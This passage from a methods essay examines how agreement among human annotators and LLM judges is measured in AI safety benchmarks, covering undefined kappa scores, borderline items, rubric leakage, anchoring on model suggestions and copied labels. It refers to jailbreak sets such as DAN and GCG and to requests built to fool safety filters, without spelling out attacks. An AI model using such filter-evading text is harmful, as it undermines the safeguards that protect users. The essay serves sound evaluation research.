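DAN has more unanimous items than GCG but a much lower κ. If each response got three labels, each either safe or unsafe, the reason is that DAN's labels are more unevenly split between the two classes. (The table's caption specifies only a minimum of two raters.) When three annotators split over two labels, one of the three pairs still agrees, so raw agreement for DAN is 0.92 + 0.08/3 = 0.947. A κ of 0.527 then implies chance agreement of 0.887, so about 94% of the labels fall in one class. For GCG, the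 same steps give raw agreement of 0.867, chance agreement of 0.515, and only 59% of labels in the larger class.

Combined with the majority counts, these figures determine how many responses got zero, one, two or three "unsafe" labels:

| Annotators who chose "unsafe" | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 89 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| GCG | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Puzzler | 22 | 4 | 32 | 42 |

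These counts reproduce the published κ values to three decimal places, and whole-number solutions also exist for the other sets, so each item probably had three labels.

DAN's 92% unanimity comes almost entirely from 89 responses that all three annotators called safe. At least one annotator called the other 11 unsafe, and all three agreed on only three of those. For GCG, at least one annotator called 52 responses unsafe, and all three agreed on 32 of them. With only 11 DAN responses the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think the annotators recognised harm better in the DAN set, despite its higher unanimity.

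Puzzler's κ is even lower than DAN's, but for a different reason. The sample has plenty of both labels, and the annotators disagreed on more than a third of it. In 32 of the 36 disputes, two annotators chose "unsafe" and one chose "safe". One annotator may have had a higher threshold for harm than the others, but the published figures don't show whether the same person dissented each time.

### When every label is the same

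The two scores of 1.000 are different. *CourtGuard* says in its main text that experts verified a 100% success rate for an adaptive attack. That statement is about AdvBenchM, a set of 50 responses generated with DeepSeek R1, so it doesn't show that all 50 responses in the separate Adaptive Attacks set were unsafe.

The appendix provides better evidence. On the Adaptive Attacks set, recall equals accuracy for every judge, as it must if all 50 responses are unsafe. On Alpaca, several judges have 100% accuracy without catching any unsafe responses, which is possible only if there were none. Since the annotators were unanimous on both sets, they must have marked every Adaptive Attacks response unsafe and every Alpaca response safe.

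κ is therefore 0/0 in both cases, and neither 1.000 is a real result. This is an inference from the published tables; Suleymanov and colleagues do not state it. The most likely explanation is the harmless one that the software, or whoever filled in the table, treated complete agreement as κ = 1.

The error raises the headline figure. Suleymanov and colleagues average the nine κ values and report 0.786, but without the two undefined values the average is 0.725. Pooling all 850 responses and calculating a single κ from the reconstructed labels gives about 0.82. This is higher because Alpaca and Adaptive Attacks together supply 150 responses on which everyone agreed, some safe and some unsafe.

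Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, handle complete agreement on a single label more carefully. They tested 20 services that resell access to AI models, checking, among other things, whether the services had inserted harmful packages or commands into the code they returned. In the first round, two authors reviewed 64 suspicious candidates and judged all of them benign. The paper reports complete agreement but calls κ undefined because the labels do not vary. It also calls κ "undefined, not 1.0" for a set of six answers to knowledge questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same wording for a sample in which every rating is a pass.

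In the second round, the two authors reviewed 43 more candidates, agreed that 40 were benign and split on the other three. Raw agreement was 93%, but κ is zero or slightly negative, depending on how the three "harmful" labels were divided between them. Over both rounds they agreed on 104 of 107 candidates, but never agreed that a candidate was harmful. There may have been no harmful additions to find, and they settled all three disputes as benign. But their agreement can't show whether they would have recognised a harmful addition.

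The same pattern appears when a few items fall in the rarer class. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), three reviewers annotated accounts of aviation incidents. All three agreed on whether an account mentioned a contributing factor in 220 of 232 accounts (94.8%), yet κ was 0.059. They found no such factor in any of those 220, and only one or two reviewers found one in each of the other 12. The same reviewers reached a κ of 0.858 on technical factors, so they were not careless in general.

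*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, provides a milder example. Two annotators labelled 1,440 responses. They agreed on which variety of Arabic was used in 98.1% of the responses and on whether the response was safe in 85.8%, but κ was lower for variety (0.419) than for safety (0.714).

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* has all three situations in one table, though for language models instead of people. The study checks whether a judge gives a response the same label after translation into five other languages. On advice and automated decisions, where refusals were rare, GPT-4o mini's refusal labels matched 100% of the time, and the table has a dash in place of α. Two other judges' labels matched 99.89% of the time, with an α of 0.00. On violent and criminal requests, Gemma's labels for helpfulness matched 100%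 of the time, but they included both "yes" and "no", so α is 1.00.

Excluding uncertain items can also make a sample easier after labelling has started, because annotators are most likely to differ on those items. Wu, Zhao and colleagues had one batch of 108 answers to knowledge questions, three of which were marked uncertain. They agreed on the other 105, for a κ of 1.0. They disclose the exclusion and adjudicated the three separately, which is good practice. Counting all three as disagreements would lower raw agreement to 97.2%.

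### Whether agreement falls on harder items

The argument that the items were too easy holds only if the same people, following the same rules, would have agreed less on harder ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed.

The better evidence comes from *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from AI regulations in 13 language settings. Its requests come at increasing levels of difficulty. Seed requests break or respect a single rule. Refined requests hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic language, or mention something forbidden for a legitimate purpose. Attack-enhanced requests add text meant to fool a safety filter. The benchmark also contains model responses, which the researchers designed to fall close to the line between safe and unsafe. For each language and type, ten people judged 20 items against the relevant rule.

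Individual annotators matched the benchmark's labels 88.1% of the time on seed requests, 82.8% on both refined and attack-enhanced requests, and 72.6% on responses. The drop from seed requests to responses appears in all 13 language settings, so it is unlikely to be caused by one group of annotators.

These percentages measure how often people agreed with the benchmark's labels, which came from five language models, rather than how often people agreed with each other. Part of the drop could come from the models' mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that the majority label of the ten annotators for each response matched the benchmark 82.7% of the time. On the rest, about 45 of 260 responses, the annotators tied or mostly chose the other label. Individual carelessness would rarely produce that result, so people and models seem to have read the rule differently on these responses.

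The drop is more striking because Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of the five models gave it the same label. The 72.6% therefore describes responses that were fairly clear by this measure, and people would presumably have matched less well on the discarded ones. However, comparing requests with responses doesn't test difficulty alone, because reading a response against a rule is a different task from reading a request.

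Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, offer a more direct comparison, and it barely supports the argument. They studied AI agents that operate a phone. In one of their examples, a user asks for a song and the agent arrives at a page that demands payment. The agent may stop and ask, which is safe, or tap the subscription button, which is unsafe. It may also do something useless, such as tapping elsewhere. Two experts labelled the same outputs without seeing each other's labels, the model's name or the automatic scores. The researchers reported agreement separately for a representative group and a borderline group:

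| Outputs | Number | Raw agreement | κ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 (0.685–0.866) |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 (0.570–0.910) |

Agreement hardly fell, but 40 outputs are too few to rule out a substantial drop, since 34 agreements out of 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 94%. Tang and colleagues may also have had good rules for awkward cases. Their experts marked incomplete, malformed or misdirected actions as useless unless the action was unsafe. A default like that can settle many outputs that would otherwise be hard to classify, so items that look borderline to the people who choose the sample aren't always borderline under the rubric.

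So a perfect score would not necessarily have fallen sharply on harder items. That depends on whether the rules cover those items, and researchers have to include some to find out.

### What a high average can hide

Even when borderline items cause a lot of disagreement, an overall score may not reveal it. Suppose that 90% of a sample is easy and annotators agree on 99% of it, while the other 10% is borderline and they agree on only 60% of that. Overall agreement is

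0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951.

In a sample of 1,000 responses, the annotators would disagree on 9 of the 900 easy ones and 40 of the 100 borderline ones. Correcting for chance doesn't make this difference visible in the overall score. If each group has equal numbers of safe and unsafe labels, κ is 0.90 overall, which is "almost perfect" on the usual scale, but 0.20 on the borderline responses.

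A score of 100% is harder to get from this mixture. With 90 easy and 10 borderline responses, the chance of no disagreement is 0.99⁹⁰ × 0.60¹⁰, or about 1 in 400. With 100 easy responses it is 37%, about 150 times as high. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the sample contained few items on which these annotators were prone to disagree. It does not show whether the researchers happened to pick clear responses or the rubric made difficult ones clear.

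This uncertainty applies to the perfect score reported by Li and colleagues. Their sample had enough of both labels that an imbalance between them doesn't explain the result. But although the sample covered many models and kinds of harm, it may still have consisted mostly of clear refusals and clear compliance.

The composition of the sample matters most when researchers use the labels to validate an LLM judge. One version of Suleymanov and colleagues' system, built on GPT-OSS-20B with a single round of debate, correctly classified all 150 responses in the Alpaca and Adaptive Attacks sets. On the other 700 responses it made 70 errors, an accuracy of 90%. If they had validated it only on the Alpaca and Adaptive Attacks sets, where the reported κ for human agreement was 1.000, they would have found no errors.

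A poor judge can look excellent on a sample where every item has the same correct label. ShieldGemma 9B, a safety classifier from Google, scored 100% on Alpaca and 0% on Adaptive Attacks. It called nearly everything safe and caught 12 of the 345 unsafe responses in the whole test.

A judge may also be used later on a different mix of responses. Suppose a judge is right on 99% of easy responses and 50% of borderline ones. It would score 94% on the mixture above, but under 75% on a red-teaming set in which half the responses are borderline. Its accuracy on borderline responses is also difficult to measure, because the human labels are least reliable there.

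The safety classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on their benchmark shows a similar decline. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.97 on seed requests, 0.90 on refined requests and 0.66 on responses, where it caught only about half of the violations. Difficulty explains only part of the decline, because the benchmark's training data included requests but no responses. Still, testing the classifier on seed requests alone would have greatly overstated how well it performed on responses.

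Human agreement also predicts only imperfectly which items a judge will get wrong. Suleymanov and colleagues' annotators disagreed most on Puzzler, but a judge that prompted Llama 3 70B to reason about each response scored 92% there. The same judge scored 51% on DrAttack, where the annotators had a κ of 0.826. Adding items that people disagree on is therefore not enough to test a judge, because it may fail on items that people find clear.

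### Whether a sample should be mostly easy

Researchers can reply that a good sample should contain many easy items. If most of a model's responses are plain refusals or plainly harmless, a sample in which half the items are borderline misrepresents the model. Annotators would agree less on that sample than on the model's ordinary output, and readers might reject labels that are adequate for estimating how often the model causes harm.

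This reply is right when researchers want an average over the pool of responses that the labels or the judge will be used on, and they sample at random from that pool. Easy items should then count in proportion to how common they are. If 95% agreement is good enough for the average, it doesn't matter much that the remaining disagreement is concentrated in a tenth of the sample. Mishra and colleagues roughly follow this plan, since they drew their 1,050 human-labelled items from the corpus that their judge then labelled.

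The reply is weaker when researchers have filtered the pool before sampling. If they discard every item on which a benchmark's models disagree, as *BABELSAFE* partly does, they can't claim that the remaining items represent what users send. The reply fails if people will later try to defeat the judge, because they will look for responses it gets wrong and soon make the original mix of items irrelevant.

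Random sampling may also be insufficient when harm is rare. Suppose that in all 40 disagreements on borderline responses in the mixture example, the same annotator chose "harmful". That annotator would report a harm rate four percentage points higher than the other's. This difference matters little for a model that gives harmful responses half the time, but it would more than double the rate in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, where 3.66% of responses are labelled harmful.

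## The case that the rubric or the interface gave the answer away

Annotators can agree perfectly even on hard items if they can choose the label from a cue in the rubric or interface instead of judging the response. For example, a rule may determine the label from the first few words, or the screen may show where the prompt came from. This problem, rubric leakage, can occur without cheating, and the annotators may not notice it. Two people who never see each other's labels can still follow the same cue.

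Leakage is easy to confuse with a clear rubric because both make labels predictable. If the response were replaced with a very different one while the cue stayed in place, the label would change with the content under a clear rubric, but not where the cue had given the answer away.

### Where the answer can leak

Suppose a user asks how to remove a shop's security tags without paying. The response opens with "I'm sorry, I can't help with theft" and then explains how thieves do it. If the rubric requires annotators to mark every response that apologises as a refusal, they will all label this one incorrectly. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, the two annotators disagreed on some responses of this kind. A rule about apologies would have removed that disagreement and hidden the reason for it.

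The interface can also reveal the expected label. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the response names two and warns about the gas they produce. Annotators who see "Category: chemical weapons" above the response may well call it harmful, while those who see "Source: home safety questions" will probably call it safe. The name of the test condition ("model with safety training removed") or an LLM judge's verdict is an even stronger hint. In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, annotators who took the label from the prompt would agree with each other perfectly and be wrong about half the time.

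*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) provides an unusually clear example involving an LLM judge. The paper tested whether models notice that a programming request is impossible, for instance because it names a software package that does not exist. The judge saw each response together with a memo explaining why the request was impossible. Some models used their whole output limit on reasoning and never gave an answer, yet the judge often labelled these responses as refusals. The label presumably came from the memo, since there was no answer to read. Dasu and colleagues added a rule that bypasses the judge in such cases, which affected 33 of 6,137 responses.

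Simply removing the memo would not have worked, because a judge that hasn't been told a package is fictional can't recognise code that relies on it. Annotators of safety labels sometimes need background too, such as whether a chemical is toxic, and it is hard to give them that fact without also giving them the expected label.

Hiding the label may not be enough if another cue remains. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used a language model to decide whether final US federal regulations had adopted wording from public comments on the proposed versions. To check the model, they mixed 51 cases it had marked as adopted with 19 others. They hid the model's labels from the annotator but highlighted the words that the comment and the rule shared. The annotator confirmed 80% of the 51 cases, but also found adopted wording in most of the other 19. Spangher and colleagues conclude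 that the model does not exaggerate how often agencies adopt wording. The highlighting may also have made adoption look likely in nearly every case.

Annotators' prior knowledge can also give the answer away. If a user asks how to pick a lock and the response describes in general terms how locks work, an outsider might hesitate between "safe" and "partly compliant". Two researchers who wrote the rubric may remember that they created the middle category for such responses. If they also expect a new training method to produce more partial compliance, and can tell which model wrote the response, they have a second reason to choose the same label. Authors are often the best-trained annotators available, as Li and colleagues' two coders probably were, but their agreement is weaker evidence about the written rules than agreement between outsiders would be.

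Finally, a team may measure agreement on the same items it used to improve the rubric. Suppose annotators disagree about a response that explains phone location sharing to someone who wants to follow an ex-partner. The team adds a rule that explanations of ordinary phone features are safe, and the annotators agree when they label the item again. If the team began with 20 disputes in 100 items and wrote a rule for each, agreement on those items would reach 100%. On 100 fresh items with another 20 potential disputes, the same rules might settle only half, which would give 90%. Dasu and colleagues sensibly calibrated six rules in their judge's rubric against human labels, but measuring how well such rules work requires fresh items.

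### When annotators see a suggested label

A suggested label is the easiest of these cues to study, because researchers can show it to only some annotators. In theory, it can raise agreement a great deal. Suppose a screen suggests "harmful" for half the items and "safe" for the rest. Two annotators who don't see the suggestions would each match them 70% of the time, independently of each other. They would then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items, a κ of 0.16.

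Now suppose each annotator accepts the suggestion without thinking on a random half of the items and judges the rest as before. Each matches the suggestion on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% of items, so they agree with each other on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%, and κ rises to 0.49. If they accept it without thinking on 80% of items, κ reaches 0.77. These figures are the same whether or not the suggestions are correct. Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect, because the correction uses only how often each annotator chooses each label.

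Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested the effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccines. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for someone whose relatives had influenced a health decision, and could apply several to one quote. Five crowdworkers labelled each quote in each condition, and each annotator took part in only one condition.

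The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels after the quote as "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list as "Suggested tags from AI". For a fourth group, the interface highlighted the suggested labels among the answer options in advance. Schroeder and colleagues then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also applied:

| Annotators who applied the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
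|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The highest figure for full consensus, 38%, came from the group with highlighted labels. It means that, for an average quote, all five people applied 38% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, not that they agreed about 38% of the quotes. The measure excludes labels that people applied without a suggestion and labels that everyone rejected, so it can't be compared directly with the agreement scores in safety papers.

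The annotators do not seem to have been careless. They failed 11.6% of simple questions that tested whether they understood the task, and suggestions made no significant difference to this rate. They took longer with suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per quote) than without them (54 seconds), though they also had to answer an extra question about how good the suggestions were. They reported feeling more confident with suggestions, and knowing that the tags came from AI did not noticeably change how helpful they found them.

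The suggestions also changed the results drawn from the labels. A majority of annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to only 4 quotes in the control group, but to 19 with GPT-4's suggestions in view. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided majority labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1 70B, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

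The increase in F1 is worrying for anyone who validates an LLM judge against human labels. If annotators see the judge's verdict before they decide, the validation partly measures how readily they accept it. But full consensus stayed far below 100% even with highlighted labels, so suggestions alone would not explain a perfect score on a task this open-ended.

Model suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India using 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without them, and each of the four interviews had one expert in each condition. With suggestions, the experts' average agreement with the model (Cohen's κ) rose from 0.439 to 0.715, and they worked more than twice as fast.

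The suggestions affected some experts much more than others. One expert's κ with the model rose only from 0.60 to 0.62, while another's rose from 0.29 to 0.84. The second expert was repeatedly interrupted, and the two conditions involved different interviews, so any one expert's change is weak evidence of the suggestions' effect. But κ was higher with suggestions for all four experts and on all four interviews. The study does not show whether suggestions made the experts agree more with *each other*, because no two experts labelled the same interview under the same condition.

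In an earlier stage of the study, the experts drew up the list of topics themselves, and those who started from GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its topics instead of adding their own. All four experts agreed on a final list that included five topics GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance. A safety interface that gives annotators a list of possible harms may also lead them all to overlook a harm that isn't listed, even if they agree closely about the ones that are.

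Neither of these studies concerned harm labels. Both used 20 possible labels, and often more than one was right, so a suggestion had a lot of room to influence people. It would have much less room with a yes-or-no question about an obviously harmful response, but might have just as much if the response were borderline.

The nearest direct test is in *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines images and text. Its annotators normally saw a model's separate labels for the image and the text, with explanations, before judging the combination. To test whether these hints biased them, the researchers had the same annotators label 500 new items without hints. κ was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. After a filtering step, it was 0.94 in both cases, and the researchers conclude that the hints had a negligible effect.

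This is some evidence that hints don't always have much effect on agreement on safety labels. But the hints described the parts of each item, while the annotators had to judge the whole, so the hints gave less away than a judge's verdict would. The annotators had also worked with hints before, and may have kept looking at such items the way the model does. Hints can also shift everyone's labels towards the model's without changing the κ between annotators. The filter changed κ much more than the hints did, and a reader who saw only the 0.94 would not know that the annotators had started at 0.57.

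### Checking a label instead of giving one

Many teams show a person the model's label and ask whether it is right. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call the danger the rubber-stamp effect, in which people approve labels without examining them. They write about search engines, where assessors judge whether a document is relevant to a query. They cite experiments in which assessors who saw a model's answer first tended to accept it, even when it was demonstrably wrong, and they expect the problem to get worse as people tire.

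The experts who checked OASIS, the benchmark for AI agents, worked this way, so part of their high agreement may come from provisional flags that none of them had a strong reason to change.

Spangher and colleagues are unusually open about the difference, describing their human check in the appendix as "a verification check, not a blind re-annotation". Language models produced all the labels in their pipeline, and one of the researchers checked a sample from 11 steps. The researcher saw the model's label along with the inputs it was based on, and upheld the label on 97 of the 102 items that could be decided.

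The main text reports that "human annotators" validated 50 labels from each of the 11 steps, with 95% accuracy, and does not mention that they could see the labels. The appendix, however, describes one annotator and about ten items per step, and its table adds up to 104 items. The 95% matches 97 out of 102, so the appendix is probably the accurate account. Readers who stop at the main text would think the check was larger and more independent than it was.

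Spangher and colleagues also ran a blind check on one step, in which a model decided whether two claims made the same point, related points, different points or opposing ones. With the model's label in view, the annotator agreed with it on all 7 pairs. In a separate sample of 52 pairs with the label hidden, agreement was 86.5% (κ = 0.80). Seven pairs are too few to show that seeing the label raised agreement, since an annotator with a true agreement rate of 86.5% would still agree on all 7 about 36% of the time. Whether or not the first figure is inflated, the blind figure is the better guide to the model's accuracy because the label could not influence the annotation.

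Dasu and colleagues used a procedure that falls between the two. They first labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, marking each as a hallucination (code that relies on something that doesn't exist or can't work), a refusal or a correct answer. They then reviewed every response where they and the judge disagreed, and settled on a final human label. Eight disagreements remained, giving the published 94% agreement and κ of 0.91.

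The second look can only raise agreement, because the reviewer rechecks only the responses on which the human and the judge disagreed. Each time the reviewer decides that the judge was right after all, a disagreement becomes an agreement. Suppose blind agreement was 118 out of 138, or 86%. If the reviewer then sided with the judge on 12 of the 20 disagreements, agreement would rise to 130, or 94%. The real starting figure may have been much closer to 94%, but it can't have been higher.

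Many of these changes may have been real corrections, since people misread things and a disagreement with the judge is a good reason to check. But this method finds a human error only when the judge gave a different label. If both made the same mistake, it stays in the gold labels and counts as a success for the judge. Dasu and colleagues could have avoided this one-way effect by also re-examining a random sample of the agreements and hiding from the reviewer which label was the judge's. Publishing the blind figure alongside the final one would also have helped. For a different label, which records how a hallucination shows up in the code, they report a simple blind comparison with 29 agreements on 30 responses, a small sample but an easier score to interpret.

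### Do suggestions make labels better?

Defenders of suggestions can reply that they may raise agreement by reducing mistakes. A suggestion might help an annotator notice a dangerous step near the end of a long response, or remind a tired annotator of a rule. If so, high agreement among assisted annotators would reflect better labels, and blind labelling would leave in errors that suggestions could have prevented.

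*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) provides the best support for this reply. Experts in medicine and in teaching marked the steps of reasoning in students' written diagnoses, such as forming a hypothesis or evaluating evidence. Some received suggestions from a model that was only moderately accurate, and were told to accept a suggestion only if they would have made the same choice without it. In each field, two other experts never received suggestions. All the experts had done the same task before without suggestions.

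Among the assisted experts in teaching, agreement (a form of Krippendorff's α) rose from 0.64 before the study to 0.77 in the first round with suggestions. Agreement also rose in the control group of unassisted experts, from 0.65 to 0.73, presumably through practice or because the texts were easier. Only about 0.05 of the assisted experts' 0.13 increase can therefore be attributed to the suggestions.

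Assisted experts agreed with the model more than unassisted experts did, by about 0.1. But in teaching they also agreed with the unassisted experts (0.68 on average) about as well as the unassisted experts agreed with each other (0.69), so Schulz and colleagues consider the bias negligible. That seems fair for their experts, who accepted only a little over half of the suggestions. However, the comparison was with other people's labels, so it doesn't show that the assisted labels were more accurate. In medicine, some of the extra agreement with the model persisted after the suggestions stopped. A similar effect is possible in the hate-speech test, where the same annotators worked first with hints and then without.

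Schroeder and colleagues' results can't settle the question either, because the study treats the majority answer from unaided crowdworkers as correct, and GPT-4 might have noticed things they missed. Schroeder and colleagues accept that assisted labels would be preferable if researchers had good reason to think the model's suggestions were more accurate than people's own judgments.

One way to test for anchoring is to give groups of annotators suggestions from different models. The groups' labels should move towards each other if suggestions help people see the right answer, but towards their own model's labels if people anchor on whatever they see. Schroeder and colleagues gave one group GPT-4's suggestions and another Llama's, so scoring each model against the labels people made with the other model's help would be informative. Schulz and colleagues tried something similar by giving each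 expert a personalised model, and agreement among the assisted experts fell. They attribute this to the different suggestions, but the result is hard to interpret because the personalised models were also less accurate and agreement fell among the unassisted experts in the same round.

Even this design has a gap, because two models can make the same mistake and lead both groups to it. A more decisive experiment needs items whose correct labels are known in advance, and some suggestions that are deliberately wrong. Dietz and colleagues propose planting flipped labels in this way to find out whether annotators are paying attention. Researchers would randomly decide whether an annotator sees no suggestion, a correct one or a wrong one for each item. With invented figures for accuracy, the two explanations predict different results:

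| | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions help people judge | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| People follow suggestions | 80% | 95% | 50% |

The column for wrong suggestions is the one that separates them. Agreement among annotators could rise under either explanation, so it would not help.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people review AI-generated labels on a task with objectively correct answers, and counted how often they left a wrong label in place and how often they changed a right one. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI changed more right labels, but they were more accurate overall because they left fewer wrong ones in place. More than half of the participants had not filled in the survey on attitudes, and they performed much like those who were more positive about AI.

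Known answers are harder to find for harm, but researchers can write some responses themselves. For example, they can write one that includes the step that makes a procedure work and another that looks helpful but leaves that step out. Dasu and colleagues similarly built their benchmark on a fact anyone can look up, whether a package exists.

Such an experiment might well find that suggestions make labels more accurate on average but less useful for validation. Suppose an LLM judge is right on 900 of 1,000 items, and annotators behave as in the bottom row of the table. Unaided, they would label 80% of the items correctly and catch 80 of the judge's 100 mistakes. If they saw the judge's verdicts, they would label 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% correctly but catch only 50 of its mistakes. The assisted labels would be better for training data, but the unaided ones would be better for finding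 where the judge fails, even though they contain more errors and would probably show lower agreement.

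## The case that labels were copied or produced by a model

An annotator who sees a suggested label can still read the response and reject the suggestion, but one who copies a label does not assess the response at all. If the second label for each item is copied from the first, agreement is perfect however hard the items are and however vague the rubric is, because the study contains only one judgment per item.

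### One judgment under two names

Labels can be copied or produced by a model in four ways. The simplest is that annotators share answers. Crowd workers paid per item can save time by copying each other's labels, and colleagues in the same office may ask each other about hard cases.

Two annotators may also each paste the response into a chatbot and ask for a label. The labels look independent because neither annotator sees the other's, but if the chatbots are similar, both labels come from nearly the same source. The researchers may never find out, because they did not make a model part of the labeling process.

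A team may reuse labels for identical items. Models often refuse in the same few words, and it is sensible to label such a refusal once and have software copy the label to the rest. But counting each copy separately can raise raw agreement. Suppose 400 of 1,000 responses are the same refusal, and the annotators disagree on 30 of the other 600. Raw agreement is 97% if the 400 copies count separately and 95% if they count once. Reuse can also produce wrong labels when the responses match but the prompts differ, since "Yes, that's safe" is harmless after one question and dangerous after another.

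Finally, two annotators may discuss an item, agree on a label and enter it under both names. The label may be better than either person's first attempt, but the two entries will always match.

Reused labels and consensus entries are legitimate if the researchers disclose them, because readers can then exclude those items when judging reliability. Shared answers and undisclosed model use are worse because the second annotator has not checked anything, even when the labels are right.

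Copying has to be nearly complete to produce a perfect score. If an annotator copies a share c of the labels and judges the rest independently, κ rises from the value it would have had without copying to about c + (1 − c)κ. In Mishra and colleagues' sample, where κ was 0.66, copying half the labels would have raised it to 0.83, which is "almost perfect" on the usual scale but well short of 1.0. Even if 60 of 100 labels were copied, two people who agree 92.6% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of agreeing on all of the other 40. Occasional copying therefore explains a surprisingly good score better than it explains a perfect one. A perfect score on hard items suggests something that affected nearly every item, such as a procedure for entering labels.

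### A consensus entered for both coders

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) openly describe such a procedure in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of research on protecting retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Thirty-two annotators, two per paper, filled in 34 fields for each of 118 papers. κ is 1.00 for 15 of these fields, which hold free text such as a rationale or the location of the evidence in the paper.

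Two people who write a rationale separately would hardly ever choose the same words, so independent work would be very unlikely to produce this score. As stated in the appendix, the score "reflects consensus text entry rather than an independent reliability estimate".

The 15 scores of 1.00 still affect the median κ of 0.94 that the main text gives for all 34 fields. That median lies between the 17th and 18th highest scores. Since the 15 scores take up the top places, these are the second and third highest of the other 19. The median is therefore close to the best result among the fields that could show disagreement, rather than a typical one. The appendix gives a median of 0.87 for the 14 strictly categorical fields, which is the better guide.

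Even the categorical scores depend on how completely the coders logged their disagreements. Liu and colleagues reconstructed the first-round labels from that log, assuming that both coders in a pair had given the final label wherever the pair had logged no disagreement. Any difference that a pair settled without logging therefore counts as agreement. On the most important field, what each paper's main experiment measured, the coders agreed on 89.8% of papers, with 12 logged disagreements.

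In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two researchers sorted survey answers into themes, reached a concordance coefficient of 0.65, and then resolved their conflicts to reach "100% final agreement". A paper that reported only the final figure would appear to have perfect agreement.

### What a second round does to disagreement

An experiment with language models gives a reason to check whether discussion removes mistakes, and so makes agreement afterwards worth more than agreement before, as defenders of consensus labels can argue. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged whether computer programs were correct, which Shu could establish by running them. The models first judged each program alone. In three further rounds, each saw the other six models' verdicts, with short extracts from their reasoning, and decided again.

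| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.5% | 91.8% |
| First debate round | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| Second debate round | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| Third debate round | 99.3% | 92.4% |

Unanimity rose by 60 percentage points over the three rounds of debate, 56 of them in the first, while accuracy barely changed. In the blind round before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 of 291 programs, and 8 of those verdicts were unanimous. After the third round, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. Sending split votes to a human for checking would have caught 16 of the 24 errors before the debate and none of the 22 after it.

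Most of the convergence came from the models reconsidering their verdicts, not from copying or persuading each other. When Shu asked them to reconsider carefully without seeing any other verdicts, unanimity rose by about 80% as much as it did in a full debate round. When they saw the other models' verdicts but not the reasons, it rose by 91.5% as much. However, when models changed their verdicts in the full debate, 96% of the changes were towards the majority they had seen.

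The 291 programs were also easier than the original 600. Shu dropped any program for which a model failed to give a readable verdict in some round, and the dropped programs tended to be the ones on which the models had disagreed.

This experiment tested models, and people may behave differently. Two annotators who discuss a response may notice a dangerous step that one of them missed, and there is no obvious reason why people who take a second look on their own would converge as these models did. The experiment is more directly relevant to datasets such as *BABELSAFE*, which takes its labels from five models. Agreement among models in such a panel is informative only if each one labels alone.

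### How often crowd workers use models

The best-known estimate of undisclosed model use is now mainly of historical interest. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and checked it against records of what workers had typed and pasted. The classifier attributed 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33–46%) to a model, depending on how strict they made it. Because there were so few summaries, the confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%.

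A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, had used a model. In a second experiment, asking workers not to use a model and showing them the text as an image reduced the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards was less useful, since only 11 of the 31 whose speed or pasted text indicated that they had used a model admitted it.

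Newer estimates vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Under 10% of participants on Prolific seemed to have used a model for at least one open-ended answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use. They inferred use from signs such as copying and pasting, without knowing for certain who had used a model, and each version of the survey had only about 50 participants.

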